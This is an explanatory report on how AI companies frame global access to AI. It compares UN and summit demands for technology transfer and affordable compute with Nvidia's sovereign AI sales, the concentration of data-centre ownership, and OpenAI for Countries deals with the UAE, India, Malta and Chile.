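# How AI companies frame global access: sovereign AI, country partnerships and compute credits

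## What poorer countries ask for and what the companies offer

Global access to artificial intelligence (AI) concerns which countries can use, adapt and build AI systems, and on whose terms. It became a regular subject of diplomacy in 2024, when the United Nations General Assembly agreed without dissent that developing countries were falling behind. In the texts they have sponsored or signed since then, poorer countries have mostly asked for technology transfer and affordable computing power. A few American companies control much of the technology and computing power, and they have responded with their own approaches. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, urges governments to build "sovereign AI". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signs partnerships with countries, Microsoft publishes figures on how many people use AI, and Google runs programmes in Africa.

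### What a country needs, and who has it

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training until the model does its task well. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working for months. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips per user, but they are needed for as long as people use it. Engineers can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on their own data, such as crop advice in a local language, and a university can do this with a handful of chips.

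All of this work needs compute, meaning chips, data centres to house and cool them, and steady electricity. A country also needs data in its own languages and people with the skills to use these resources. UN Secretary-General António Guterres's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) lists much the same needs and adds a national strategy, which 84 per cent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. It sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Its modest target for the lowest tier is enough compute, data, skills and reusable models to run experiments and adapt what others have built.

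Chips are the hardest item to get. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, puts 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That leaves roughly 18 per cent for the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states.

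Ownership of the chips is just as concentrated as their location. By Epoch AI's count, which misses some owners, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Oxford researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu checked the websites of nine leading cloud providers (companies that rent out computers over the internet) and found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. More than 150 countries had virtually nothing. The count excludes machines that nobody rents out, such as a ministry's own cluster, so it is best read as a measure of what a start-up could rent in its own country.

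A start-up can rent computing power from abroad, but in Africa this can be difficult. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2026), who track compute across the continent, list payment systems incompatible with the providers', volatile exchange rates and strict laws on where data may go. Qubit Hub's *Insights from the Africa AI Village at UNGA 80* repeats a UN Development Programme figure that 5 per cent of Africa's AI developers have the computing power they need. The figure comes without a method, so it is better taken as a rough indication of the shortage's scale than as a measurement.

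### The demand in its own words

Several documents set out the Global South's demands for AI technology, though people often speak of them as a single demand. Their wording differs in ways that matter to anyone asked to pay.

Technology transfer appears most plainly in the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution that China proposed and more than 140 countries co-sponsored, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). The Assembly encourages states, especially rich ones, to increase "the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms". The last four words are a stock phrase in UN texts. They leave the owner of a technology free to decide whether to transfer it and what to charge, so a company that sells a licence at full price has satisfied them. The Assembly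 also wants countries to have equal opportunities to design and develop AI "while respecting intellectual property rights". The resolution does not mention compute, and the closest it comes is "access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills".

Price became part of the discussion two months later, when UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, in September 2024. A UN adviser told Euronews (2024) that a global AI fund, with contributions from governments and companies, could supply training, compute, models and data "at lower than market costs". UN members did not set up a fund in the Compact, but left the Secretary-General to propose "innovative voluntary financing options".

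He did so in July 2025, and his text is the most specific of these about compute. It proposes a Global Fund for AI, starting at $1 billion to $3 billion, to help a group of the least equipped countries move up one tier within two to four years. It also proposes matching countries with companies willing to provide services, including compute credits, at cost or below market rates. Every contribution would be voluntary. For example, large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, which would raise $100 million to $500 million on a trillion dollars of sales. Technology transfer now appears only in a single case study, from Nepal.

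The proposed fund is small compared with the industry it would draw on. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, estimates that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, the whole fund equals 13 to 39 hours of their spending.

In the Global AI Summit on Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which lists 52 countries as signatories, African governments make commitments of their own and ask little of anyone else. They promise to deploy "distributed sovereign compute infrastructure" and to give universities, research centres and start-ups "affordable high-performance computing". They also announce a $60 billion fund of public, private and philanthropic money, though it is less clear where the money will come from. Guterres, who cites the fund, remarks that several such announcements name no definite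 source of money. Because the signatories ask little of others, the declaration does not use the terms "voluntary" or "mutually agreed terms". It does not mention technology transfer either. In May 2026, African leaders called for investment across "the full digital and AI stack", from broadband to data centres and cloud services, according to People Daily's *Forward Summit declaration* (2026).

The declaration of the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 is the most widely endorsed of the recent texts and also the least demanding. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. They recognise the importance of "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources", but mention neither compute nor technology transfer, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about two pages.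 Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration, which probably explains much of its vagueness. Indian officials wanted more than this. In an article summarised in The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*, Kavita Bhatia and Anurag Deb of the government's IndiaAI programme argued that developing nations need wider access to compute and data to turn from "AI takers" into "AI makers".

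So the explicit request for transfer dates from 2024 and was conditional on the owner's consent. The later texts are about affordability, and by New Delhi the focus had shifted again to getting AI used. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same shift in its review of the AI summits. Paris in 2025 took up access to infrastructure, and New Delhi a year later was mainly about "diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes". Those last terms are much closer to the ones the companies use.

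### Transfer, concession, sale and credit

Technology transfer means passing on the knowledge, rights and equipment that let the recipient build, run and change a technology without the supplier. In a small example from Nepal, a health organisation called Possible trained community health workers in AI-assisted diagnosis, installed open-source medical records and set up telehealth centres with donated equipment. Concessional access means access on better terms than the market offers, such as a grant, a cheap loan or reserved capacity. In a commercial sale, the buyer pays the market price for what the contract provides. For a cloud service, that means use for as long as the buyer keeps paying. A compute credit is a voucher for a fixed amount of one company's cloud or model services, usually with an expiry date.

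The price a country pays for AI doesn't determine how much control it gets. A government can get control of the technology by paying full price for it, or use a free service and have nothing left when the service ends. Suppose a university in a low-income country wants to offer farmers advice in their own language, and a donor will give it $100,000 worth of help.

If the help comes as credits, work can begin within days on up-to-date chips, and the university doesn't have to wire a building or pay for electricity. Two years later, the credits have run out or expired. The university keeps the data it collected and some staff who know one company's tools. It also keeps the fine-tuned model if it started from an open one and downloaded the weights. If it fine-tuned a company's closed model, the result normally stays on the company's servers. If the farmers are still using the service, the university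 must now pay the list price or shut it down. Rebuilding everything on a competitor's system also costs money, and when that cost is high enough to keep a customer from switching, economists call this lock-in.

If the donor sends servers, $100,000 buys a modest machine or two, which may spend months in shipping and customs. Two years later, the university still owns them. It has paid for power, cooling and repairs throughout, and its technicians have learned to maintain the machines because nobody else would. But the hardware has aged: according to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, so it rises roughly sixfold over two years. Older hardware is a serious handicap for frontier research but may hardly matter for a farm-advice service in one language.

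The donor could instead pay to train a group of engineers and give them a model under an open licence, which lets anybody run, alter and share it. The model will work just as well after two years, and engineers who have adapted one open model can adapt the next. This option comes closest to technology transfer. It can still fail completely, because the engineers have no machines of their own and the best of them may leave for better pay abroad. Guterres suggests incentives for graduates to stay, which is sensible but rather hard to fund. A careful university would ask the donor to split the money between the two options.

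Four questions show these differences, and they apply equally to an offer made to a whole country: who owns what is provided, who can cut it off, what know-how stays, and who pays and on what terms.

A state that owns a data centre outright can still be cut off, because it may need US permission to buy more chips. The United States applies export controls, which require a licence before certain goods, software or services go abroad. *An Open Door*, from CSIS, another American think tank, warns that controls aimed at China could also stop developing countries from building their own systems. The controls have been getting tighter, as *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported in early December. When companies offer know-how, it matters whether people learn to operate and change a system or only to use a product. Companies may also want something other than money in return. Under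 the Secretary-General's matching scheme, they would offer cheap services "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools".

### Why the companies prefer partnership

The companies' general case starts with the argument that chips and data centres on the present scale have to earn a return, or investors will stop paying for them. A firm that handed over its best models and methods would be giving away what its customers pay for, and would lose the revenue it needs to build the next generation. A continuing commercial relationship can also benefit the customer, because a supplier that expects next year's fee has a reason to repair faults and replace old models, while the donor of a server does not. Guterres accepts a fair part of this argument. He writes that neglected regions will become "new markets for innovation, services and growth", and recommends that the least equipped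 countries combine a small amount of local compute with rented cloud services.

The other argument for using a finished model is speed. A teacher or a nurse with a phone can use one today, whereas a national model takes years to build and may be out of date by the time it is released. Use of finished models has spread quickly. Middle-income countries accounted for more than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). That share somewhat overstates how widely people there use it, because middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's population. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) describes adoption in low-income economies as still "very limited".

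The argument from speed is strongest against a country that wants to train a large model from scratch. Most of the texts call for something in between, the means to adapt existing models on affordable machines, which would involve a much shorter delay. The argument from returns has a more serious problem, because expected returns in the two lowest of the Secretary-General's tiers are often too low to attract enough private money. In the lowest tier, he describes private companies' engagement as "extremely low to non-existent". If companies base their offers on expected returns, the countries with the least compute will be the last to receive one.

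## Sovereign AI: Nvidia's case that every country should produce its own

Nvidia's advice to governments sounds closer to technology transfer than anything else the American companies propose. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive until November 2026, told governments to produce AI themselves, with their own infrastructure, data and workforce. Nvidia calls this sovereign AI. The company would sell the chips, and the country would have to find the electricity, the data and most of the people.

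### Huang's argument

Huang made the case for sovereign AI in Dubai in February 2024, in a conversation with Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates. Al Olama asked Huang what he would do as the leader of a developing nation, according to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO: Every Country Needs Sovereign AI*. Huang said he would first turn the country's language and cultural data into its own large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. "It's not that costly, it is also not that hard," he said. In Davos in January 2026, he called language and culture a country's "fundamental natural resource" and compared AI infrastructure with roads and electricity, according to ANI's *Jensen Huang Urges Nations to Build Sovereign AI to Protect Culture* (2026). He accepted that countries can import AI, but argued that open models now make it feasible to build their own.

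Nvidia argues that a nation's data holds its culture and is a resource that belongs to the nation. The nation should therefore refine that data at home, as an oil producer might build its own refinery. It considers this affordable, so it says governments should get on with building the infrastructure.

The claim about culture holds up fairly well. OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims, as disputed. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this answer, which contradicted the South Korean government's position, prompted efforts to build Korean models. The paper also mentions SEA-LION, a model from Singapore's government that did better on Indonesian languages than the leading commercial models. Commercial models have improved a lot since then, so that lead may be gone, but greater fluency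 doesn't resolve disagreements over how a model should describe Dokdo.

It is less clear that the data belongs to the nation. Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted rights against the federal government over their own data since 1998. Data also differs from oil because anybody can copy it. The large AI companies have probably already copied most of what a country has put on the public web, so refining it at home gives the country its own product but no monopoly.

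A government's position is strongest with records that nobody else holds. Nvidia's July 2026 guide, *How Nations Are Deploying AI for Strategic Priorities*, includes two examples of this. France's finance ministry uses AI to search millions of documents, and prosecutors in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul use it to make justice records easier to find. Nvidia doesn't mention a national model built from scratch in either case.

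### What a national model costs

Whether Huang was right about the cost depends on what kind of model the country wants. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations for every weight in the model and every token of training text (a token is a word or part of a word). A fairly small model with 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

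6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the job takes about 500,000 chip-hours. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that costs $1.5 million. Salaries, failed runs and data collection could easily cost more than the chips.

Adapting an open model of the same size costs far less. With 10 billion tokens of local text, the same calculation gives about 330 chip-hours, or $1,000. Engineers are then the main expense, and Huang's description of the work as "not that costly" is fair.

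It stops being fair as the plans grow. A model a hundred times larger takes a hundred times as much computation on the same text. India has launched a $1.1 billion sovereign AI programme, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. Owning the infrastructure is the expensive part. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said in the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that it could earn $40 billion in revenue from one gigawatt of data centre with its newest systems. At that rate, the owner of a one-megawatt site would pay Nvidia about $40 million, plus the cost of the building and power.

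For most public services, an adapted model would probably do. Few languages have anything near 15 trillion tokens of text, so a model built from scratch for their speakers would also have to learn mostly from English and other large languages. Adapting a model does mean giving up control over its original training, and a little extra training on local text will leave some of the base model's gaps and slants in place. *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026), from the market research firm Counterpoint Research, treats this as a real difference and tries to separate "truly sovereign" models from those that are only "nationally branded". But in Davos, Huang himself relied on open models to show that the plan was feasible, and that version of his argument is more convincing for a poor country.

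It also weakens the case for starting with infrastructure. An adaptation job of 330 chip-hours would occupy an eight-chip server for less than two days. Unless the server has other work for the rest of the year, renting would have been cheaper.

Building data centres also carries risks. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) collected public reports on 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers in 12 per cent of them. The rate was 16 per cent in Kenya, 21 per cent in Nigeria and 30 per cent in Pakistan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty.

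The best argument for building a local data centre anyway is shared demand. If universities, hospitals and start-ups can together keep the machines in use, the centre also spares them payments abroad and gives technicians equipment to learn on.

### Who buys

So far, the buyers of sovereign AI are mostly in rich countries. Nvidia made more than $30 billion from sovereign AI in its fiscal year 2026, which ended in January 2026, according to its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). That was more than triple the previous year's figure and about 14 per cent of its $215.9 billion in revenue. The sales were mainly to customers based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

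Kress told investors on the same call that she expected countries to spend on AI in proportion to their GDP. This forecast is reasonable but discouraging for low-income countries, because AI infrastructure would then be spread about as unequally as income. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), she said that the company's AI infrastructure was running in nearly 40 countries with a combined GDP of $50 trillion. Their average GDP is therefore about $1.25 trillion, more than twice that of any African country.

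Nvidia's sovereign revenue rose by more than 80 per cent year on year in the quarter to April 2026 and more than tripled in the quarter to July, though the company did not give dollar amounts. For the quarter to October, Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion. The category that includes sovereign sales, along with AI clouds, industry and other enterprises, brought in $47.5 billion, up 195 per cent, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

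In the quarter to July, Nvidia made its sovereign AI sales mainly through regional cloud companies, which buy the chips and rent them out, rather than directly to governments. Kress explained in August that a country will give such a company land and power "in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler", such as Amazon or Microsoft.

Nvidia also helps some of these companies borrow. Lenders usually want a customer who has committed to rent the whole data centre for years. Nvidia instead promises to pay for part of the capacity whether or not anyone uses it, which guarantees the company a minimum income. In return, Nvidia takes a share of the rental revenue above that minimum. "We get paid twice," Kress said, once for the hardware and again from the rent. This could matter a good deal in Africa, where probably few customers could sign a contract long enough to satisfy a bank, though the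 local company would still give up part of its income.

Cassava Technologies is the test of this approach in poorer countries. In mid-2026 Nvidia announced it as a partner cloud for Africa, and in August Kress named it among the companies that combine local land, power and operating skills with Nvidia's equipment. African developers could rent chips from a company in their own region. Nvidia's announcement shows that it has an African partner, but it doesn't give Cassava's prices, number of chips or number of users, or mention a discount, so it provides little evidence of how much computing an African start-up can afford. Rising rental prices make chips harder for such a customer to afford. In May Kress told investors, as good news, that renting an H100 cost 20 per cent more than at the start of the year.

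### A change of wording and of chief executive

By August 2026, Nvidia had retitled its post about the Dubai talk "Every Country Needs AI" and changed "sovereign AI" in the text to "AI adapted for each country". It kept Huang's quotations and the opening line that every country needs to own the production of its intelligence. The July 2026 guide similarly calls for local ownership without using the word "sovereign". Its ingredients for a "national AI strategy" include a trained workforce and AI factories (Nvidia's name for data centres built to train and run AI models) that are "locally owned, operated and governed".

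Nvidia doesn't explain the change on either page, and Kress still used the term "sovereign AI" with investors on 26 August.

Huang no longer makes the case for Nvidia. On 12 November 2026 the company announced that he had resigned with immediate effect and that Kress would be interim chief executive. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the board's chair attributed his departure to "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". The board does not intend to reinstate him.

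### Territory, operator and chips

"Sovereign" can describe several kinds of control. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three of them: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies design the chips in them. It applies these questions to nine cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. The same researchers count 32 countries with specialised AI data centres, which means that most countries have none on their territory.

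Richardson and colleagues looked at who runs the data centres. They searched 193 countries for projects, including planned ones, up to the third quarter of 2024, and found some in 123. They used an AI search tool to find sources, and people checked every entry. Few projects' chip counts are public, so they used the money invested, $360 billion in all, as a stand-in for computing power.

| Who operates the data centre | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
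| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company or body from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Who operates a data centre matters because the United States and China can both compel their own companies to hand over data, wherever they store it. In its July guide, Nvidia recommends models that run on local infrastructure, "subject only to local laws". A data centre in Nairobi that an American company operates would not meet that condition.

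Richardson and colleagues take an outside estimate that 54 per cent of the world's compute is on US soil, add 48 per cent of the remainder, and conclude that US law could reach about 76 per cent. They point out that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates. The large "unknown" row is a serious weakness, and the researchers probably missed many Chinese projects. The data predates most of Nvidia's recent sales to regional clouds, so local operators may well have a larger share now. Nvidia's approach does help here, because a local company runs the machines.

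Building its own AI does not reduce a country's dependence on American chips. Every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify the chips used American designs. Counterpoint Research later studied more than 80 countries outside the United States and China, and found that about 55 had developed their own language models. Nvidia's chips were used for 92 per cent of these models (Einstein, 2026, *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research’s Sovereign AI LLM Index*). Benzinga's *Nvidia’s Next AI Gold Rush Is Here* (2026) reports this as a share of models, so it doesn't measure how much computing each country did. AMD came next with 4 per cent, but it is also American, so a government that switches to it gets a second supplier and is still subject to US export controls.

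A chip supplier's government has less power over a data centre than the company operating it does. The operator can lock a customer out the same day, whereas if Washington refuses an export licence, the country can't buy new chips but the ones it has keep running.

### The comparison with oil

Some critics think Nvidia and the cloud companies are selling the appearance of independence. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* calls this "sovereignty as a service". Its first example is Nvidia, whose hardware is going to countries from Denmark to Thailand.

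Yew and colleagues develop the criticism by comparing the AI industry with the oil industry in the Middle East before nationalisation. They first compare the sales pitches. Oil companies associated their product with modern life and national strength, and the researchers print a 1942 Esso map that presents oil as "key to victory" beside a 2024 Nvidia map of sovereign AI projects. They then compare the relationships between companies and states. Under a concession, a foreign company obtained exclusive rights to land in an oil-producing territory. The state remained formally sovereign, but the company controlled what happened there. Yew and colleagues argue that a company that supplies "sovereign" AI can gain similar control through technology, and can end up defining what sovereignty means.

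Yew and colleagues admit that the comparison with oil companies is imperfect. Oil companies came to buy a resource the country already had, whereas AI companies come to sell one. Oil is also found only in certain places, while AI companies present AI as something every country can grow. But the researchers argue that a company's role as seller can hide what it takes from the country, above all data. They recommend that governments trace where their data goes and measure how much technology companies actually transfer.

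Measuring the transfer is good advice whatever one thinks of the history. The comparison to concessions fits Nvidia's business less well, because a concession was exclusive and a country that buys Nvidia chips can still buy others. The data risk also lies more with whoever runs the cloud or the model than with the chipmaker.

In one respect, though, a country that buys chips is worse off than the oil states were. The oil states could eventually nationalise the industry because the oil was under their own land. A government that seized a data centre would get ageing machines and no claim on the next generation of chips.

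### What remains if the supplier leaves

Defenders of sovereign AI can fairly reply that older machines are still worth having. In February 2026 Kress said cloud companies had sold out much of their capacity on Nvidia's six-year-old chips, so customers evidently still find them useful. A country that owns its hardware, has downloaded an open model and has trained its own technicians would keep all three even if Nvidia stopped selling.

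They can also point out that no country can be completely independent. The United States relies on a Taiwanese company to make its best chips. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, finds choke points at every stage from minerals to talent and recommends "managed interdependence". Under that approach, a government would list what it depends on at each stage, spread its purchases among several suppliers and insist on technical standards that let it move its work elsewhere.

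This is sensible, but leaving Nvidia gets harder with time, because much AI software is written for CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, and each new project built on it adds to the cost of switching. Switching is possible, since LUMI, a large supercomputer in Finland, runs on AMD chips and supports several European AI projects. Europe can afford to maintain both kinds of machine, but a country with money for one small cluster has to choose a single supplier. The most it can do is hire a local operator and ask its engineers to write software that would also run on other suppliers' chips.

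## Country partnerships: what OpenAI for Countries provides

A government that buys Nvidia's chips still needs a model to run on them and people who know how to use it. Since May 2025, OpenAI has offered governments the finished product, and in some countries a data centre to run it in, under the name OpenAI for Countries. Its agreements range from a $30 billion data centre project in Abu Dhabi to a memorandum with Chile that commits neither side to spending anything.

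### The offer of May 2025

The programme is an offshoot of Stargate, a joint venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank build AI data centres in the United States. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, several countries expressed interest in a Stargate of their own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*. In response, OpenAI (2025) offered to help build data centres in partner countries, so that sensitive data could stay within their borders, and to give citizens a ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. It promised to keep strengthening the security of its models and the buildings that house them. It would also set up a start-up fund with each country, using local money as well as its own.

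Partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI would coordinate the work with the US government, and it aimed to start with ten projects.

The investment clause sends money from the partner country to data centres in the United States, the reverse of concessional access. A Gulf state can treat this as an ordinary investment and may earn a good return. A poor country could hardly afford that investment or a data centre at home. OpenAI's one-gigawatt project in the United Arab Emirates costs $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. At that rate, 100 megawatts would cost $3 billion, the most that Guterres proposed as starting money for the entire Global Fund for AI. In the programme's first month, Schwartz (2025) asked in *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*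 whether countries could afford it.

### What a partner may change

OpenAI keeps control of its models wherever they run. In a paper on the programme's security, it lists its guiding principles: to maintain its lead in technology, to build an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the most advanced AI infrastructure in America. Nobody gets access to its models or intellectual property without its direct approval. OpenAI also assesses the risks of each new model before deploying it, and warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain sites, so a country could host a data centre and not get the newest model.

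These precautions are reasonable for a company whose main asset is a file that a thief could copy. They also mean that a partner country can use a model but has no rights over it.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out how far a partner can adapt ChatGPT. It argues that governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us", and that only a few countries can build a leading model, so the others should adapt the best one available. Huang gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to produce AI at home. The first trial is a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not "the substance or balance of facts". If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer has to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

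Under this rule, South Korea could have a ChatGPT that writes better Korean, but probably couldn't make it stop describing Dokdo as disputed. It could do that with an open model. Whether a country should want this power depends a good deal on who governs it. OpenAI's approach gives a government less sovereignty than an open model would, but it may protect citizens more, because the rule that limits an elected government in Seoul would also stop a dictator from changing the answers schoolchildren get.

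### From building to use

By January 2026 eleven countries had joined OpenAI for Countries. The agreements with Argentina, Australia, Norway, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom included new data centre capacity. Estonia and Greece agreed mainly on AI in schools, and Ireland and Italy on help for start-ups and workers. Germany planned to give civil servants OpenAI's models through a cloud service from the German software company SAP. The eleven countries have more than 350 million people and a combined GDP of about $15.4 trillion, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). That is roughly $44,000 per person, about three times the world average. Argentina is the poorest of the eleven, and none is in Africa.

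The same month, OpenAI changed its main offering. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now runs the programme, announced new work on education, health, skills certificates, cybersecurity, disaster response and start-ups. None of this involves building a data centre, so countries that could never pay for one can take part. Jordan, Kazakhstan and Trinidad and Tobago were among the first to join the education scheme.

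Osborne (2026) explains the new emphasis in *How countries can end the capability overhang*. The "capability overhang" is the gap between what AI tools can do and what people typically do with them. OpenAI compares AI with steam engines and semiconductors, which brought their largest economic gains once people put them to everyday use. The comparison is historically fair, and the governments at the New Delhi summit were moving towards the same view. This view also redefines a country's main problem as too little use of AI, which would make the solution more subscriptions and training, both of which OpenAI sells.

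OpenAI measures the overhang by counting reasoning tokens, which a model produces while working out an answer. It calls these "thinking capabilities". It counts only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, because they all have the same tools. A power user, at the 95th percentile, uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. Power users use almost three times as many per message, so they probably also send somewhat more than twice as many messages. Among the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, the leading ones use three times as many reasoning tokens per person as the lagging ones.

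The token count measures how much work the model did, which is a poor guide to what the user gained. A programmer can use a huge number of tokens on a bug that turns out not to matter, and a nurse can get the right dose from one short question. The sevenfold gap is also hard to interpret without a comparison, since the heaviest users of almost anything, such as telephones or libraries, use it far more than the typical user does.

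Selection bias is a bigger problem for the comparison between countries. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam rank at the top, ahead of many richer countries. But a year of ChatGPT Plus costs $240, roughly 15 per cent of Pakistan's income per head, so the Pakistanis who pay for it are likely to be professionals who use it heavily for work. OpenAI acknowledges this bias. The figures also leave out people who use other companies' models, so a country whose engineers prefer Gemini or DeepSeek could wrongly appear to be behind.

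They do support the narrower conclusion that handing out accounts is unlikely to close the gap, because everyone in the sample already had a subscription and most made light use of it. Even among paying users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, 19 per cent had never tried data analysis. The training in Osborne's programme is therefore probably worth more than the licences.

### Four deals compared

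OpenAI's deals with the UAE, India, Malta and Chile have little in common. The table compares them on the four questions.

| Deal | Who owns it | Who can cut it off | What know-how stays | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate UAE | An Emirati-led group builds the site; OpenAI owns its models | OpenAI for the models, Washington for models and new chips | Building and running a very large data centre | The UAE and its partners; the UAE also invests in US sites |
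| OpenAI for India | A Tata business has the data centre; OpenAI owns its models | OpenAI, or Washington | Running the data centre; certified staff | OpenAI is the data centre's customer; Tata is ChatGPT's |
| Malta's ChatGPT Plus | OpenAI | OpenAI, or whoever funds the subscriptions | Users' own practice | Citizens pay nothing |
| Chile's memorandum | Nothing to own yet | Either side can walk away | Civil servants' training, if it goes ahead | Nobody has committed money |

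Stargate UAE is by far the largest of the country partnerships. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and a matching Emirati investment in American data centres. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The cluster is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus.

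War has since disrupted the larger plan. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reported in September that officials expected to spread the rest of the campus over several sites and were considering putting some of it underground. Work on the first phase continued. In late October the first 200 megawatts were still due before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

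If the partnership ended, the UAE would have the buildings, the power supply and engineers who know how to run them. It could look for another tenant, though it would need US government approval for new American chips.

In India, OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data centre business of Tata Consultancy Services, starting with 100 megawatts and possibly growing to a gigawatt (OpenAI, 2026). An Indian company therefore earns money from the infrastructure and could later rent it to someone else. Tata also plans to give ChatGPT Enterprise to hundreds of thousands of its staff, and Indian universities and colleges get more than 100,000 ChatGPT licences for education.

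The India deal is probably the best of the four for the host country, but it does less for Indian researchers than you might expect from the number of megawatts. The capacity is meant to run OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't mention a share for universities, though it does in Norway. India also had unusual bargaining power because it has more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users and a company large enough to build the data centre. Few countries could ask for the same terms.

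*OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus. At list price, this is worth $240 a year to each person who would otherwise have paid, and people can start using it immediately. But it leaves the least behind of the partnerships, because when the free access ends, users keep what they have learned and made but must pay or lose the service. Typical Plus subscribers use little of what the product can do, so the benefit to Malta will depend heavily on whether someone teaches people to use it.

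Chile signed its memorandum on 17 November 2026. The science ministry and OpenAI will explore the use of AI in the ministry's paperwork, train civil servants and offer start-ups technical advice and mentoring. A joint team still has to set the goals, and the two sides have yet to agree what each will provide. Constantin quotes OpenAI's statement that the memorandum sets "no investment or purchasing commitment". Chile has gained nothing from it so far, but it has no obligations under it and can still ask for training that covers several companies' tools, or for help with open models. The government can judge OpenAI's proposals against its existing AI plan, which has 177 actions across 14 ministries.

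### "Democratic AI" and the first partner

Chris Lehane, then OpenAI's vice president of global policy, said in presenting the programme that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). Later that month, OpenAI announced the UAE, a federation of monarchies, as the programme's first partner.

OpenAI's choice of the UAE as a partner can be judged against the examples it had given of democratic AI. One was people's freedom to choose how they work with AI. The deal does fairly well here, since OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available across the country. Another was preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. His roles don't prove any abuse, but they put the country's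 main AI infrastructure in the hands of the person responsible for state security, in a country where the national parliament is only advisory.

OpenAI also named a free market with free competition as a principle. The UAE's agreement to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips is hard to reconcile with that principle.

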